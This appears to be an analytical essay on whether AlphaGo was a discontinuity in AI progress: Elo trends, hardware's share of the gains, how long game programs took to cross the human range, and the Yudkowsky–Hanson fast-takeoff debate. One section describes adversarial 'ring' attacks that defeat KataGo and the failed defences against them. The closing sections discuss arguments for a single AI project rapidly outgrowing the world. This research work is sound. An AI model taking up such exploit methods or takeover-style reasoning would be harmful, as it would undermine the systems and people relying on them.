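| Crazy Stone | 2015 version | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | 6 dan on KGS |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2015 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | Won 494 of 495 games against other programs |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
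| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

CPUs are ordinary processors, GPUs are graphics chips that also run neural networks well, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The ratings come from the 2016 and 2017 papers by Silver and colleagues, who gave each program five seconds a move and tied the scale to Fan Hui's professional rating of 2,908. Fan Hui did better in informal games with less thinking time and won two of five.

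### What each version changed

To see what the policy network, the value network and the playouts each contributed to the first AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues tested the one-machine version with parts missing. Without the value network, it had a rating of 2,416. That design, a policy network guiding an ordinary tree search, is close to what Facebook was building at the time, and it accounts for about half of the machine's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone. Adding the value network supplied the other half. The policy network alone, choosing moves without any search, rated 1,517 and won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. (Brundage wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search. That is true of the version without playouts, which still searched.)

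AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and trained for longer. Its value network also learned from better games. The earlier value network learned from games between copies of the policy network, while the new one learned from fast games that AlphaGo played using its search. DeepMind repeated this new process several times. These changes and the faster chips added 595 points in five months.

The biggest gain came with AlphaGo Master, which followed AlphaGo Lee by ten months and was 1,119 points stronger. It used a single network both to propose moves and to estimate the winner. That network was residual, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Silver and colleagues later trained networks with and without these two features on the same set of games, and found that each feature added about 600 points. Together the two features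 would explain the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master, but they were tested with AlphaGo Zero's search, so the close match may be partly luck.

Master still started from human games and used playouts and some hand-written features of the board. AlphaGo Zero dropped all three and gained another 327 points. Learning without human games is the best-known change in the series, but it came with the smallest increase in rating. The change mattered more for efficiency. After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero running on four TPUs beat AlphaGo Lee, which used 48, by 100 games to none. Without search, the full version's network rated 3,055, nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan with its 176 GPUs.

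### Christiano's calculation

During the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how far ahead of schedule all this was:

1. Before AlphaGo, Go programs gained about 200 Elo points a year.
2. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012.
3. At the old rate, 3,200 points would take 16 years.
4. Only five years had passed, so the program was 11 years ahead.

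He then subtracted at least two years because the program ran on faster hardware. He also thought that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength, and concluded that seven to nine years sounded about right. In a note added later, he raised his best guess to about ten years, "all things considered", without showing a new calculation.

Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but the rating he used is AlphaGo Zero's, from that program's 2017 paper. The wrong name makes no difference to the estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, which came slightly later, beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of only 70 Elo points.

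The date of the starting point makes more difference. The rating of 1,929 is for Crazy Stone's 2015 version, so Go programs gained the 3,256 points between it and AlphaGo Zero in under three years. Christiano's date is still defensible because the best programs had hardly improved since Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012. According to *Computer Go*, Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida in 2013 with a four-stone handicap, the same handicap Zen had needed the year before. Counting from 2012 also avoids treating the recovery from that plateau as part of the jump. The table gives both dates.

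| Version | Points above Crazy Stone | Years of progress at 200 points a year | Years ahead, starting in March 2012 | Years ahead, starting in March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,215 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1,810 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2,929 | 14.6 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,256 | 16.3 | 10.7 | 13.7 |

The program that beat Fan Hui was therefore two and a half years ahead of the trend from 2012. Even with this later starting date, more than three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's lead over the trend came after the first win, when people already knew that DeepMind had a very strong program.

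Christiano's rate of 200 points a year is rough, but DeepMind's own ratings give it some support. GNU Go, which won the full-board event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, has a rating of 431 on the same scale, and Crazy Stone is 1,498 points higher. That is a gain of about 250 points a year if programs reached Crazy Stone's level in 2012, or about 170 if they reached it in 2015. (DeepMind tested a later version of GNU Go than the one that won, so the true rates may be slightly higher.) AlphaGo Zero was about seven years ahead of the trend using the faster rate and the 2012 start, or about 17 years ahead using the slower rate and the 2015 start.

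The early versions of AlphaGo look unremarkable against the longer trend, which rises one stone a year from HandTalk's level in 1997 and reaches 6 dan in 2008. If 6 dan corresponds to Crazy Stone's rating and a stone is worth 230 points, programs should have reached a rating of about 3,580 by October 2015. AlphaGo Fan was almost two years behind that trend, AlphaGo Lee was on it, and AlphaGo Zero was about five years ahead. However, HandTalk was probably weaker than its result suggested, which would lower the trend line and make every version of AlphaGo look more advanced.

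### Ratings from self-play

A high rating on DeepMind's scale isn't necessarily good evidence of strength against other opponents. AlphaGo's versions got their ratings mostly from games against each other, and they shared much of their design and training. A newer version can learn to exploit mistakes in an older one that a human or an unrelated program would rarely exploit. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings come out "unrealistically high". To limit the problem, they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings, but those matches can only fix the levels of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. The highest ratings still depend on games between AlphaGo versions.

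The strength of DeepMind's Master can be estimated without self-play ratings by looking only at its games against people. It won all sixty, which is consistent with any winning chance above about 95%, so it was probably at least 500 points stronger than its opponents. Brundage's chart puts Lee Sedol at around 3,500. If Master's opponents were about that strong, its rating by the start of 2017 was at least 4,000, which is five and a half years ahead of the trend from 2012. The real figure could be much higher, since an unbeaten record gives only a minimum.

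### How much of the jump was hardware

Brundage argued in March 2016 that people should adjust AlphaGo's result for its resources before calling it a breakthrough. Hardware was his main example. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181, only slightly above Crazy Stone and possibly no better than the experimental Zen19X. The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and reached 3,168. Much of the apparent improvement in software might therefore have come from using more hardware.

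The same set of tests also gives a reason to doubt this conclusion:

| GPUs | CPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, which put it 809 points above Crazy Stone. The next 278 GPUs and nearly 1,900 CPUs added 430. The one-GPU version probably had a bottleneck, because it had to run both of its large networks on the same chip. Hardware accounts for 79% of AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone if the baseline is the one-GPU version, and 21% if it is the eight-GPU version. The second figure seems to me a fairer measure of what the cluster added, since other Go programmers could have afforded a machine with a few GPUs.

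The one-GPU rating may also exaggerate how much weaker that version was, because in the published results it played only other versions of AlphaGo, with two seconds a move. Facebook's program also suggests that hardware mattered less than this rating implies. Brundage notes that its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, yet held only 5 dan. Still, if one counts only the eight-GPU version of AlphaGo, the lead over the 2012 trend shrinks from 2.5 years to 1.2, so hardware accounts for about half of that small lead.

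The hardware argument is much weaker for the later versions, which used fewer chips as they got stronger. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) lists rated chip power of more than 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan, about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and very little for Master and Zero. The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage projected that more thinking time might be enough to bring the October program to about Lee's level. DeepMind also improved the program, and AlphaGo Lee was nearly 600 points stronger than AlphaGo Fan even when both had five seconds a move.

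DeepMind used far more computing power to train AlphaZero than AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Fan's networks trained on 50 GPUs for a total of 29 days, or about four GPU-years, not counting the computing power used to generate 30 million self-play games. AlphaZero's training for Go took about 41 TPU-years, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). A forecaster who tracked only the chips used during a game would have missed this growth.

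### Team size, data and missing programs

AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than earlier Go programs. Brundage thought progress should surprise people less when a large group of experts works on a problem. The team's size is a good explanation for the jump, but it doesn't make the jump smaller. A forecaster in 2014 would have had to know that a company was about to assemble such a large team, and there is no accepted way to convert extra researchers into Elo points.

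Brundage raised the same issue about data. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, and he wanted to see whether it could manage with self-play alone. AlphaGo Zero did, and within 24 hours it was beating an identical network that DeepMind had trained on human games for comparison.

DeepMind's comparison chart left out two recent rivals, Zen19X and Facebook's darkfmcts3, but including them changes little. Facebook's program was 5 dan, a rank below Crazy Stone, so it would not have raised the record. Zen19X, at 7 dan, would have raised it by one rank, or about 230 points, cutting AlphaGo's lead by roughly a year. But Zen19X reached that rank almost four months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so it should be compared with AlphaGo Lee. Brundage himself expected the missing programs to reduce the gap only slightly.

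### Stones or Elo points

Christiano first measured the jump in handicap stones. Go programs had gained about a stone a year since 1980, and he estimated that AlphaGo Zero was seven to ten stones above that trend, with about three of them due to computing power, which put it five or six years ahead. Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He asked how the chess record would look if measured in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had tried different measures after the fact until one made AlphaGo look predictable. He considered going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years an enormous leap.

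Christiano replied that by a stone he meant 230 Elo points, DeepMind's figure for one amateur dan, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. He then redid the calculation in Elo and got the larger estimate. The estimate rose partly because he corrected his inputs, as he had also understated how much programs had to improve to reach Lee Sedol's level.

At amateur level, rating points and handicap stones agree well. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo, running on one machine, give Crazy Stone four handicap stones, which under their rules amounted to three free moves. AlphaGo won 77% of the games. That score is worth 210 points, or nearly one more stone, so AlphaGo was about four stones stronger. At 230 points per stone, its 961-point lead converts to 4.2 stones.

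At the top of the scale, the jump looks much smaller in real handicap stones than in Elo. In March 2012 programs were about three and a half ranks below the best professionals. AlphaGo Lee closed that gap four years later, a gain of slightly less than one stone a year. If perfect play is three stones above the top professionals, as Go lore holds, even a perfect program in October 2017 would have gained only six and a half stones in five and a half years. That would have put it one year ahead of the trend from 2012, or four years ahead of the trend from 2015. Measured in Elo, AlphaGo Zero was 10.7 and 13.7 years ahead of those trends.

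Yudkowsky was therefore right that the unit matters. Go players have measured strength in stones for centuries, and Grace charted computer Go that way in 2013, so nobody invented the unit to explain AlphaGo away. Elo is better for comparing Go with chess because in both games it describes the share of points one program takes from another. Stones are a better guide to how much the moves could still improve.

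### How long the lead lasted

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but it published enough for others to rebuild it. Volunteers began Leela Zero in late 2017, using their own GPUs. Facebook released ELF OpenGo in May 2018, and *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the Chinese company Tencent's PhoenixGo as another program built on AlphaGo Zero's design. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street published KataGo in February 2019.

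| Program | Date | Training cost | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | About 41 TPU-years | Beat three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| ELF OpenGo | May 2018 | About 74 GPU-years | Beat top professionals 20–0 |
| KataGo | February 2019 | About 1.4 GPU-years | Won 60% of 400 games against ELF OpenGo |
| Leela Zero | Late 2017 to 2019 | At least ten times KataGo's | Last networks well above ELF OpenGo |

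*ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes Facebook AI Research's program as the first open-source one to show convincingly superhuman play. It reports that the program, running on a single GPU, played four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had unlimited thinking time. That was 26 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and less than seven months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The developers considered their program arguably comparable to the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but nobody could check this directly or compare the program with the stronger 40-day version.

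KataGo then reached the same level with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Wu tested six changes by leaving each out of a shorter training run, and found that each sped up learning by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.65. One had the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game, so that it could learn where it had gone wrong and not only that it had lost. The six factors multiply to about nine. Wu suspects that this is an underestimate, because several changes helped more as training continued, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) also notes that KataGo learned much faster than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Later training used far more computation, however, and by 2022 KataGo's newest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

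At 200 points a year, programs would have reached AlphaGo Zero's rating between 2028 and 2031. Rivals had programs of roughly the same strength by 2018 or 2019. A jump of about ten years ahead of the trend therefore gave DeepMind a lead of perhaps one to three years, depending on which version of AlphaGo the lead is measured from and how strong the replicas were. PC chess programs took five to nine years to catch up with Deep Blue. An obvious reason Go rivals caught up faster is that DeepMind published AlphaGo's methods, and a secretive developer might have stayed ahead for longer.

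### Was it a jump?

Whether AlphaGo meets AI Impacts' threshold of ten years depends on which results one compares. The total jump to AlphaGo Zero is close to the threshold, at 10.7 years before any deductions and about ten by Christiano's final guess. But AI Impacts compares each new record with the one before it. Measured from 2012 at the old rate throughout, AlphaGo Fan was a jump of 2.5 years, AlphaGo Lee added 2.6, Master 4.8 and AlphaGo Zero 0.9. None of these reaches ten, and measuring from 2015 would raise the first to only 5.5. A large jump, of a hundred years, would have required a gain of 20,000 points, which no Go program could plausibly achieve.

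AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was much more a surprise than a discontinuity. It came years before most people expected, but AlphaGo was only modestly above the trend from 2012 and may even have been below a longer-term trend.

AlphaGo was clearly a jump if a jump means a sharp change in the rate of progress. DeepMind's ratings rose by about 2,040 points in the two years after October 2015, or roughly 1,000 a year, five times the old rate. Self-play inflates that figure, but the inflation would have to make up four fifths of the gain for the true rate to match the old one, and Master's results against professionals make that unlikely.

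It is harder to establish whether DeepMind's own staff saw a jump. In Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a contributor asks how many designs DeepMind tried before AlphaGo and how good the second-best one was, but there is no definite answer because DeepMind hasn't published dated ratings of its unfinished programs. The largest gains it has reported from single design changes are the two of about 600 points from the new network, each equal to three years of progress. AlphaGo Zero's strength also rose smoothly during training. The researchers may well have seen several sizeable steps in quick succession, while the public saw a few matches, each against a far stronger program than the last.

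## How quickly game programs passed through the human range

A program can pass through the whole human range quickly without making a jump. The time it needs is the width of the range divided by the rate of progress. In chess the range is about 2,100 Elo points wide, so a program gaining 50 points a year takes 42 years to cross it. If the world champion were only 200 points better than a beginner, a program improving at the same steady rate would cross the range in four years, with no break in the trend. A large gain can also fall outside the human range. AlphaGo's largest gain, 1,119 points between the Lee and Master versions, came after it had beaten Lee Sedol.

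Crossing times matter for takeoff because they measure how long programs stay better than some humans and worse than others. During that period, people can see what is coming and get used to it.

### Decades of research

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, from 1957 to 2006. The starting date comes from a chart by Moravec that rates a 1957 machine at around 800 without citing a source. A chart by Coles rates some machine above 1,000 in about 1950, which would make the period at least 56 years. But no complete chess program had run on a computer by then, so 1957 is more plausible.

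The end date depends on what counts as superhuman. AI Impacts chose 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list, above the highest rating a human had reached, Kasparov's 2,851. It didn't use Deep Blue's win in 1997, because a player can win a match without being the stronger player overall. Using 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years. Both dates are reasonable, since Deep Blue was roughly as good as the best human in 1997, and by 2006 anyone could buy a program that was better.

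For Go, Grace gives more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The first date rests on the guesswork about early programs described above. If beating a 22-kyu player counts as passing beginner level, the crossing had begun by 1978. Grace chose 2017 because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May of that year. Because one match is weak evidence, she added an argument from ratings. AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version, Master, 89–11, or odds of about eight to one. It would therefore be the favourite against Ke Jie if Master could beat him more than 11% of the time, which seems a safe assumption given Master's 60 straight wins against top professionals. Choosing March 2016 instead would change the total by only a year.

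Programs crossed the last part of the range much faster in Go than in chess, which these totals don't show. Chess programs reached master level, around 2,200, in the early 1980s and took about 15 more years to reach Kasparov's level, gaining a little over 40 points a year. Go programs took decades to reach 6 dan, in 2012, but overtook Lee Sedol four years later. That gap was nearly 1,600 points on DeepMind's scale, or almost 400 a year.

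Brundage suggested in 2016 that humans may occupy "a fairly small band" of possible skill, because extra hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, he wrote, better hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman in one jump. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the gain probably came from removing a bottleneck in the one-GPU version, and the entire gain equaled only about five years of progress at the pre-AlphaGo rate.

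There seems to be plenty of room above the best humans in Go. AlphaGo Zero ended up well over 1,000 points above Lee Sedol's estimated level, though self-play may have inflated the difference. Its network picked the same move as human professionals only about half the time, but this doesn't show that the professionals' other moves were worse, since two moves can be equally good. A blogger, Gavin, had inferred that they were worse in trying to measure the room above humans, but he later conceded that treating a game as a set of independent moves was a big problem with his argument.

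### Hours of training

AlphaGo Zero crossed the same range in a day and a half. Games that Silver and colleagues published from its first training run show that after three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner, and that after 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. The run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games.

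AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout, and Silver and Hassabis describe each round of training as a small improvement on the last. Human beginners learn ladders, a type of long capturing sequence, early on, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. Progress took longer above the human range. In a second run with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days to pass Master, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

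AlphaZero was faster still in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The table compares the times in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* with those DeepMind (2018) gave a year later.

| Game | Program overtaken | Time given in 2017 | Time given in 2018 | Full training, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |
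| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 30 hours | 13 days |

AlphaZero's training took only hours partly because DeepMind used so many chips. In the 2017 runs, 5,000 TPUs generated the games, so four hours of chess took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. AlphaZero also needed far more practice than any human. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games in those four hours at about 20 million, which would take a person around 2,300 years at one game an hour without sleeping.

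The decades in AI Impacts' figures cover the whole field's research, including the invention of tree search and neural networks and the wait for computers that could run them. The training times, measured in hours or days, show how long a finished method takes to learn on a particular set of machines. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run would have been impossible in 1987. Programs had also passed the best humans at Go and chess before these runs. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when DeepMind started training AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero learned chess twenty years after Deep Blue's match.

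Research time is a better guide than training time to how long society has to adapt, because a training run improves a system only as far as its method allows, and in Go people found each new method. Training time would matter more if the first system to reach human level at some important task also went far beyond it in the same run. Outsiders might then never see a system of intermediate strength, and the laboratory's staff would have only until the run ended to notice and decide what to do. Training time also limits how quickly a laboratory can turn a new idea into a strong system.

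### Other games

Crossing times for other games are harder to compare because the evidence varies so much.

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | Match against the world champion |
| Backgammon | Unclear | 1979 at the earliest | Match against the world champion |
| Arimaa | By 2004 | About 2015 | Games against three strong players |
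| Two-player no-limit poker | Unclear | 2017 | Winnings against professionals |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, high professional level only | Match against one professional |
| Dota 2 | Unclear | 2019 | Match against the world champions |
| Atari games | About 2014–15 | Not reached in every game by 2020 | Scores |

Draughts looks most like chess in how long programs took to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the crossing at about 38 years, ending when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. The match showed that Chinook was close to Tinsley's level, not above it. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can always draw from the starting position.

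Luck makes a single match a poor test in some games. In 1979 the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion Luigi Villa 7–1, but its creator, Hans Berliner, attributed much of the win to lucky dice, according to Engadget's *AIs are better gamers than us, but that’s OK* (2019). Poker also involves luck, so a fair comparison needs a very large number of hands. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player, no-limit poker.

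*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that the crossing took about 21 years, but the start and end dates come from different games. StarCraft AI programmers thought a program could have beaten a new player of the original game as early as 1998. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0 at the sequel. MaNa was around 13th in that year's championship standings, and AlphaStar's advantage depended partly on how fast it could give commands.

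OpenAI's Dota 2 program crossed much of the human range within one training effort. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes 180 days of training over ten months, during which the program played amateurs and then professionals. It beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 and defeated 99.4% of its human opponents in an online event lasting several days. Training took far longer than AlphaZero's, and people outside OpenAI could watch the program improve.

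Atari games show how much depends on which human a program has to beat. Researchers usually convert scores to a percentage:

human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the human in this formula has had two hours of practice. In Breakout that person averages 30.5 points, and random play averages 1.7. *Agent57* (2020) reports 790 points for DeepMind's program, or more than 2,700% under the formula. Brundage thought Atari programs had been near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their mean score was about 600%. But *GDI* (2021) calls it misleading to claim superhuman play on this basis, because the usual baseline is far below the best human scores. Programs passed the novice level quickly but then spent years between it and the level of the best players, and even those with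 a mean above 10,000% have remained well short of human world records overall.

Arimaa is the best-documented case of a sudden win built from small improvements. Omar Syed invented it in 2002 as a game that people could play with a chess set but that would be hard for computers. A turn has about 17,000 legal moves on average. From 2004, the best program running on ordinary desktop hardware played three strong humans each year, and the humans won convincingly every time until 2015. That year, David Wu's program Sharp won seven games and lost two.

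In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu reports that Sharp gained about 400 Elo points in the year before the match, measured against its own older versions. A way of generating promising tactical moves added 80 points. Placing pieces near the enemy pieces they could beat added nearly 80, and spreading strong pieces across the board added 35. A change that made Sharp harder to trick when it was winning added 15. The remaining 190 or so came from other changes, many of them minor, though they may not all have been small. In a profile by Harvard's engineering school, Wu said that one lucky experiment that year had "led to a huge improvement".

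Sharp's official rating at tournament speed rose by less, from 2,172 to 2,487. It had gained about 110 points a year since 2008, so the 315-point rise equalled just under three years of earlier progress. One year's progress was expected, so Sharp ended up just under two years ahead of its trend. Its earlier improvement was not visible in the results of the yearly challenge, which humans won for a decade and then lost badly.

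Go programs took 30 to 40 years to cross the human range, about as long as chess and draughts programs. They went from strong amateur to world champion in four years, which looks unusually fast for a game that people had worked on since the 1960s. Programs for newer games, though, have gone from weak to expert play just as fast.

The famous games are a biased sample. Researchers took up chess and Go because people thought they required intelligence and computers were bad at them, so games that computers mastered quickly were less likely to leave a long record. Both games also have large communities of serious players, which probably widens the gap between a beginner and a champion, and programmers started on them when computers were extremely slow. All of this favours long crossing times. The newer examples may be biased the other way, since a company is more likely to choose and publicise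 a game it thinks it can win within a few years. Outside games, AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on the standard ImageNet test.

### Superhuman players with a blind spot

After AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee Sedol in 2016, Yudkowsky reportedly described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs". A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, called this nonsense and said AlphaGo was just somewhat better than Lee. One defeat couldn't settle who was right, but six years later researchers found a much clearer example of a superhuman program with bugs in KataGo, by then the strongest publicly available Go program.

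In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early, but the trick worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it.

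The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. More search helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer.

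The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, but people could copy its method. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. With that head start, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used the same method against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

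KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two new ones. One of the new repairs alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds.

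| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gives KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones needlessly | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
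| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

Their other repair replaced the type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and it also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since a program that always faces an opponent with the same weakness has little chance to discover it. The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, and each new attacker took a lot of computation to train. But even after a great deal of practice, KataGo could not reliably defend against the ring, which a human novice can learn to do after a short explanation.

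These results don't fit the Elo system's assumption that one number can predict a player's results against everyone. If KataGo's rating is fixed, the adversary's 97.3% score against it implies a rating about 620 points higher, well above every human professional, but the adversary's losses to amateurs imply a rating far below any professional's. Circular results like these are probably rare among ordinary Go players, but that may not hold when an opponent deliberately looks for a weakness.

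KataGo can still be expected to beat a professional who plays normally, as its high rating predicts. Players used it heavily as an opponent and for analysis for several years before anyone reported the ring weakness. The rating measures average performance against the usual opponents, so a program can gain hundreds of points without improving in the positions where it is weakest. By the usual measure, Go programs left the human range in 2016 or 2017. If a superhuman player must also avoid blunders that an amateur could learn to avoid, KataGo had still not left that range in May 2024.

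## The argument from AlphaGo to a fast takeoff

People who expect a fast takeoff have cited computer Go since 2016, and Yudkowsky supplied most of their argument. He wrote about AlphaGo on the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result in January 2016, again during the Lee Sedol match that March, and when AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. He was mainly interested in what the sudden progress in Go implied about general AI.

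The main statements are Yudkowsky's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) and his *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). ("Foom" is the debate's word for one AI's ability shooting up until it exceeds everything else in the world.) Put together, the argument runs:

1. A simple, general method learned to play Go better than any human after discarding centuries of human knowledge.
2. One laboratory pulled far ahead of everybody else.
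3. The program's ability rose very fast, although it could not redesign itself.
4. AlphaGo lacks whatever lets humans learn almost anything. If progress can be this fast and this local without that ability, it should not become slow and widely shared once an AI has it.
5. General AI could therefore gain ability at least as abruptly as AlphaGo did, and within a single project.

In his earlier debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought AlphaGo Zero had confirmed this. He had also expected rapid gains to begin only when an AI started improving its own design, but he took Go as evidence that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

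In March 2016 he also argued that the human level is such a narrow band that an AI will nearly always be far below people or far above them, and he joked that programs had matched the best Go players for "a week in late January". Suppose the band covers 100 Elo points on either side of the champion, where a program would score between 36% and 64% against the champion. At the 50 points a year typical of chess, a program takes four years to cross it. At the roughly 1,000 points a year that DeepMind's ratings imply after October 2015, it takes about ten weeks. The band was narrow in Go because progress was fast, so its narrowness isn't a separate reason to expect fast progress elsewhere.

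After AlphaGo lost its fourth game, Yudkowsky added a warning to his March piece because he thought the loss partly invalidated it. He now suspected that the period in which machines are superhuman but still have flaws people can learn to exploit might be longer than he had assumed. The ring attack on KataGo suggests he was right to change his mind.

### The dispute with Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a rise in ability within a single project over weeks or hours, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the debate's predictions. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, because no single system could do all the work.

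Part of the dispute was about the relative importance of architecture, the basic design of a mind, and content, the knowledge and skill it has accumulated. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans far outdo chimpanzees, apparently because of a better design. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain that mattered because it let people accumulate culture. He argued that if someone improved the design of a few humans and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much more content.

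The other part was about trade. Hanson expected AI companies to buy and sell components, as firms in other industries do, which would keep any one of them from getting far ahead. When Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that no AI company did this, Hanson replied that current AIs were terrible and that trade would follow as they improved. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a test of that reply. DeepMind had much better AI by 2016, yet as far as he knew it had not worked with any company that sold Go programs, and AlphaGo used few of the refinements in the best open-source programs.

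### Progress in one game and progress across an economy

Hanson answered in 2016 and again in 2017. His main objection was that Go is far too narrow, because a takeoff of the kind he and Yudkowsky had debated requires one system to outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. He compared a Go program to a firm's product and general AI to a nation. A small team working in secret can suddenly make a product much better, but a nation's output comes from so many teams that no single innovation changes it much, so nations grow more steadily than firms. Hanson repeated the point in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), writing that "lumpy local changes aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes".

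Suppose the economy consists of 1,000 equally important mental tasks, and an advance like AlphaGo puts AI ten years ahead of the trend in one of them. The average across all tasks then moves ahead by less than four days. Even if such advances arrived steadily, average progress would look smooth.

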